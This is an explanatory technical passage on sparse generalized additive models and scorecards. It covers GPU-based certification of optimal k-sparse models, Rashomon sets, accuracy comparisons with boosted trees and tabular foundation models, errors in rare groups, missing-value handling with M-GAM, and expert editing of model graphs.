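In *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (March 2026), Liu, Lodi and Shafiee extended the bounds to every node of the tree and proved that the bounds converge at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks geometrically. On a logistic problem with 16,000 columns, a GPU cut the time to compute the first bound from 12.1 seconds to 1.0. The time for the full certification fell only from 160 seconds to 88, partly because the CPU still had to search for good models at each node. The team presented this as a first attempt at using the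 bounds in branch and bound, not as a full solver.

In May, Liu and Lodi (2026) removed much of this bottleneck in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*. Their solver sends up to thousands of nodes to the GPU at once and also searches for good models there, while the CPU manages the tree. The table shows their logistic regression tests on artificial data, with k = 10, λ2 = 1, a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring columns and a time limit of three hours. The previous solver is the team's own and handles one node at a time.

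| Rows and columns | New solver | Nodes searched | Previous solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 100.8 seconds | 3,865 | 7,790 seconds |
| 8,000 | 93.5 seconds | 12,939 | Time limit, 23.6% gap |
| 4,000 | 80.4 seconds | 26,861 | 10,361 seconds |
| 2,000 | 160.7 seconds | 122,299 | Time limit, 55.5% gap |
| 1,000 | 473.5 seconds | 742,719 | Time limit, 70.1% gap |
| 500 | 4,348 seconds | 3,763,479 | Time limit, 69.6% gap |

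There are about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 of 16,000 columns, and the solver needed only 3,865 nodes to rule out all but the best. The smaller problems were harder because they had fewer rows, which gave the solver less evidence to separate good features from bad ones. In the 500-column case, creating and branching nodes took 73% of the time and computing the lower bounds took only 11%, so a faster GPU alone would help little.

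The gains on real data depended on the size of the search tree. For a ten-feature linear model of the Santander bank's customer data, which has 4,735 columns, the new solver took 52 seconds and the previous one took 3,901. For a five-feature model on DOROTHEA, the new solver was slower, taking 34 seconds instead of 19, because the tree had only 11 nodes. With 45 features, it certified the model in 2,198 seconds, while the previous solver reached the time limit with a gap of 0.06%. Gurobi and MOSEK were slower in nearly all the tests, but they ran on eight CPU cores and the new solver ran on an A100 GPU, so those comparisons partly reflect the hardware.

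None of these results certifies that the 2022 scorecards are optimal. The new solvers fix the number of features, whereas FastSparse adds a penalty of λ0 for each one. If the 19-step FICO scorecard is optimal under its λ0, no other model with 19 steps or fewer can have a lower loss. A solver that fixes the number of features could therefore show that the scorecard is not optimal, but proving that it is would also require bounds for larger models. The scorecards also used little or no ℓ2 penalty, which makes certification harder. The certification tests used λ2 = 1, while the logistic scorecards used 0.001 and the exponential ones had no ℓ2 penalty. With such a small λ2, the w²/z term hardly tightens the bound. The nearly identical threshold columns would probably add to the difficulty.

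### Collecting the near-optimal models

Liu and Lodi's solver can also collect a Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. The search changes only in which nodes it discards. If the best loss is 100 and the margin is 10%, it keeps every node whose bound is 110 or less. The set counts each combination of features once, with its best coefficients. Because there may be too many combinations to list, a user can ask for only the best N, and the certificate then covers those N models rather than the whole set.

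Liu and Lodi collected the best 1,000 models for the artificial logistic data with 1,000 columns. Nearly all the features that appeared most often were true ones. The main exception was feature 599, which took the place of its neighbor, the true feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, so the data gave little reason to choose between them. A certificate of optimality would not show which feature is the true one, because it concerns only the loss on the training data.

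They also collected 1,000 five-feature models for DOROTHEA and calculated the AUC and accuracy of each. A user who cares most about one of these measures can pick the model that scores best on it without rerunning the search.

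## Accuracy, missing values and expert edits when the model replaces a black box

A lender or hospital that replaces a black box with a sparse GAM needs to know how much accuracy it will lose. In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared sparse GAMs with gradient-boosted trees, a black-box method in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Their boosted models had 100 trees, each up to three questions deep, and they used five-fold cross-validation.

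| Data | Training AUC | Test AUC | Standard deviation of test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.013 |
| Netherlands | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.006 |

The sparse models roughly matched these test results. On FICO, the boosted trees' AUC was 0.036 lower on new data than on the training data, so some of their extra flexibility only fitted noise.

The evidence is limited, however. The team ran the trees at one fixed setting instead of tuning them. The standard deviation between folds was 0.013, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of 0.01 on FICO. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) write that sparse GAMs perform essentially as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets, citing the 2022 FastSparse paper, which used only three real datasets.

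### Broader benchmarks

*TabArena* (2025) compares models on 51 datasets. The additive model it includes is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its shape functions from boosted trees. An EBM has no fixed penalty for each step and can include interactions between pairs of features, so its results are only an indirect guide to FastSparse's performance and probably overstate it.

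The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating from chess based on how often one model beats another. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a rating of 1,000 corresponds to a random forest with default settings. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, so the table also gives "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's on each dataset, as an average percentage. All five models are tuned ensembles.

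| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1,414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,292 | 14.4% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points means it should beat EBM about 80% of the time, but the typical margin is modest. If both models had exactly their average improvability on a dataset where EBM's AUC was 0.80, LightGBM's would be 0.813 and the best method's 0.829. LightGBM's advantage of 0.013 would be about equal to the standard deviation between folds on FICO. EBM also beats some black boxes. Even with default settings, its rating is 1,202, well above the default random forest's.

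The most accurate models have improved since then. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. It reads the labeled rows of a new table and predicts the rest in a single pass, without separate fitting. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the newest version beats every other model, including tuned ensembles, on TabArena's 51 datasets in one pass. *TabAbax* (2026) compares 99 methods on TabArena's 38 classification datasets. The tuned EBM ensemble has an average rank of 65 and wins 34.5% of its comparisons, and the older TabPFN-v2 is 177 Elo points ahead of it.

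Foundation models also do well in FICO's field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. CatBoost is a black box, so this result doesn't show how far behind TabPFN-3 a sparse GAM would be.

Comparisons with ordinary neural networks are more favorable to additive models. The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) finds that neural networks tended to have a higher AUC on larger datasets with more features, but the gap has narrowed over time. In recent years, neither the number of rows nor the number of features had a statistically significant effect on the difference in performance.

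Additive models lose accuracy most clearly when features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for their readability, but also describes them as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. For example, suppose that two yes/no features are independent and each is "yes" for half of all borrowers. The risk of default is 40% if exactly one is "yes", and 10% otherwise. Neither feature alone helps predict default, because the average risk is 25% whether it is "yes" or "no". The best additive model predicts 25% for everyone, while a tree with two levels can separate the two risk groups perfectly. A user who suspects such an interaction can add a column for "exactly one of the two", and FastSparse will treat it like any other column. With thousands of threshold features, however, there are too many pairs to add a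 column for each.

The near-tie on the FICO and Dutch data is therefore plausible, but it is not a general rule. Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, and TabArena's averages combine those with other problems. A user can measure how much accuracy the sparse model loses by fitting a tuned boosted model or TabPFN to the same data and comparing the two on held-out rows.

### Patterns in rare groups

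A sparse model can match a black box on average and still be worse for a small group of people. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared many algorithms for fitting GAMs on real and simulated data. They found that GAMs with few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subpopulations. They judged tree-based GAMs, which include EBM, the most trustworthy.

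Their study came out before FastSparse, but the ℓ0 penalty creates the same risk. Suppose a model gives a group of applicants a score of 0, a predicted risk of 50%, when 80% of them actually default. Each applicant then contributes 1 to the exponential loss. The best possible step for this group would reduce that by 0.2, to 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. With λ0 = 5, adding the step improves the penalized objective only if the group has more than 25 members. FastSparse would leave the error in place for a group of 20, and the overall AUC for the 8,400 applicants in the training set would hardly change.

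The closest thing to a reply from Rudin's side is in the 2021 survey by Rudin, Zhong and others. They note that an ℓ1 penalty strongly biases very sparse models, and that smoothing can hide real jumps, such as one in mortality around retirement age. FastSparse uses neither, so it avoids these two causes of missed patterns. It can still miss patterns in a group that is too small to justify the ℓ0 penalty. A user can check for this by measuring the error separately for each group that matters. If the model does badly on one of them, the user can exempt from the penalty a column that identifies the group, using the `exclude_first_k` setting.

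### Missing values

Missing values can also distort a model that looks easy to read. The FICO data use three codes for them:

- −7: no information of that type is available
- −8: there is no usable information
- −9: the credit bureau report was not investigated or not found.

Liu and colleagues did not create separate columns for the missing-value codes, so FastSparse treated them as very low numbers. In the FICO scorecard, an applicant whose external risk rating is missing gets the points from all four steps for that feature, 0.807 in total, the same as an applicant with the worst possible rating.

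The model has two steps for the time since the last credit inquiry, one at "≤ −8", which applies only to the codes −8 and −9, and another at "≤ 0". The applicant in the worked prediction had made an inquiry two months earlier, and their predicted risk was 20.5%. With a code of −8 instead, both steps would apply and the predicted risk would fall to 10.2%. With −7, only the "≤ 0" step would apply and the predicted risk would rise to 34.8%.

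The usual remedy for missing values is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate based on the other features. This makes a GAM harder to read. If the program estimates a missing x₃ as x₁ + 2x₂, the points for x₃ depend on both of those features, and a single graph cannot show the effect of x₁ or x₂. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times and averages the resulting models, which adds more complexity.

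Imputation can also discard useful information. Suppose a set of features predicts a disease with 80% accuracy, but whether a certain test is missing matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. Even if a program filled in every missing test result correctly, a model fitted to the completed table could not do better than 80%, because the table no longer records which results were missing. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, prove that such cases exist. Their method, M-GAM, keeps the information by giving FastSparse three kinds of yes/no columns:

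| Column | "Yes" when |
|---|---|
| Threshold feature | B is at or below t |
| Missingness indicator | A is missing for a given reason |
| Missingness interaction | A is missing for a given reason and B is at or below t |

A missing value counts as "no" in all of that feature's threshold columns, so the model no longer treats it as a low number. The interactions let the model change how it uses one feature when another is missing. For example, if a low credit card balance normally subtracts 0.2 points, an interaction might subtract another 0.3 when the external rating is missing. The balance then affects the score more for applicants without a rating. A user can still read this from single-feature graphs, with one version of the balance graph for applicants who have a rating and another for those who do not.

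The difficulty is the number of columns. McTavish and colleagues used eight thresholds per feature. For FICO, they also used four missingness indicators per feature, one for each of the three codes and one for any missing value. With 23 features, this gives up to 184 thresholds, 92 indicators and 16,192 interactions, which is more columns than there are applicants. They fitted the models with FastSparse's exponential loss, and the ℓ0 penalty removed nearly all of the columns.

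On FICO, an M-GAM with 20 nonzero coefficients was more accurate than several much denser GAMs that relied on imputation. The team also compared M-GAM with random forests, XGBoost, neural networks and other models on four real datasets:

- the FICO credit data
- breast cancer, with 1,756 patients
- intensive care, with 30,238 patients
- sore throats (pharyngitis), with 676 patients.

No alternative was substantially more accurate on any of them. M-GAM was also at least ten times faster than the methods that filled in missing values with anything more complex than a constant or an average.

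M-GAM had a clear advantage in accuracy only when the researchers removed additional values themselves, making the chance of a missing value depend on the outcome and on one other feature. M-GAM with interactions was then much more accurate than imputation, and its lead grew as more values were removed. This setup favors M-GAM because it adds a signal that imputation tends to erase. Such signals do occur in practice, since doctors rarely order tests for diseases they consider unlikely. On the four original datasets, however, the main benefit was a simpler model.

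McTavish and colleagues warn that models based on missingness are especially vulnerable to distribution shift, a change in the data after training. If a hospital starts testing every patient, a missing result no longer means that a doctor thought the disease unlikely, and the points the model assigns for it become misleading. Staff can at least find and remove those points in an M-GAM. McTavish and colleagues also suggest testing a lower ℓ0 penalty for adjustments to features already in the model, since such adjustments may be easier to read than new features.

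### Editing the model

An expert may object to one of a GAM's graphs. The objection may be justified, because Chang and colleagues showed that equally accurate GAMs can contradict one another. But changing the graph by hand could make the model less accurate, so Zhong and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set of sparse GAMs and search it for a model close to what the expert wants.

They begin with a fixed set of steps, which can come from FastSparse, and vary only the coefficients. Near the best coefficients w*, the loss is approximately

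L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The models with a loss of at most θ then form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is narrow in directions where the loss rises quickly and wide where it rises slowly. The real set is not exactly an ellipsoid, so the program adjusts the shape by gradient descent. It makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. In their examples, the researchers allowed a loss up to 1% above the minimum.

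For example, take a model with two coefficients whose best values are 1 and 0. The minimum loss is 100 and the limit is 101. If the curvature is 200 for the first coefficient and 2 for the second, the ellipse is

100(w₁ − 1)² + w₂² ≤ 1.

The first coefficient can move by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1. If an expert requests 1 and 2, the program returns 1 and 1, the nearest point in the ellipse. The expert gets half of the requested change because the full change would raise the loss too much.

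The team demonstrated this on data about diabetes in 768 women. The graph for blood pressure had a jump at about 60, and a user might want it to fall steadily instead. The program took 0.04 seconds to find a model that met this condition. The researchers also drew two specific shapes without the jump. Neither shape was in the Rashomon set, so the program returned the closest models it could find, in about 0.002 seconds each. Both kept a small jump, which suggests the data partly supported it. These times do not include building the ellipsoid, which took about 13 seconds for the diabetes data and two minutes for FICO.

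The same ellipsoid can show whether a dip or jump in a graph is reliable. In a model that predicts deaths among 24,508 intensive care patients, the graph for the PF ratio, a measure of lung function, had a deep dip at about 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid and found the dip in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the graph jumped upward at the same point. That bin contained only 0.012% of the data, or about three patients, so the graph could move a long way in either direction there with almost no effect on the loss. A doctor who saw only the original graph might have taken the dip for a medical finding. The count measures how common the dip is among models that fit the data about equally well, not the probability that the dip is real.

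Other conclusions are more stable. On the FICO dataset, the external risk rating and the time since the last inquiry remained important even in the models that relied on them least.

Building a new ellipsoid for every possible set of steps would be slow, since each one takes roughly five minutes or more. The program can instead merge neighboring steps in an existing ellipsoid in less than a thousandth of a second. Merging can only simplify the original model, so it cannot recover a pattern in a rare group that the first fit left out. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be too many sets of steps for a person to compare without a well-designed display.

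*FasterRisk* turns a pool of near-optimal sparse logistic models into whole-number scorecards, which give experts a simpler set of models to choose from. It multiplies each model's coefficients by a range of factors, rounds them one at a time to whole numbers, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Two of its five-line scorecards for breast cancer risk had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, although one used the lesion's oval shape where the other used a second age threshold.
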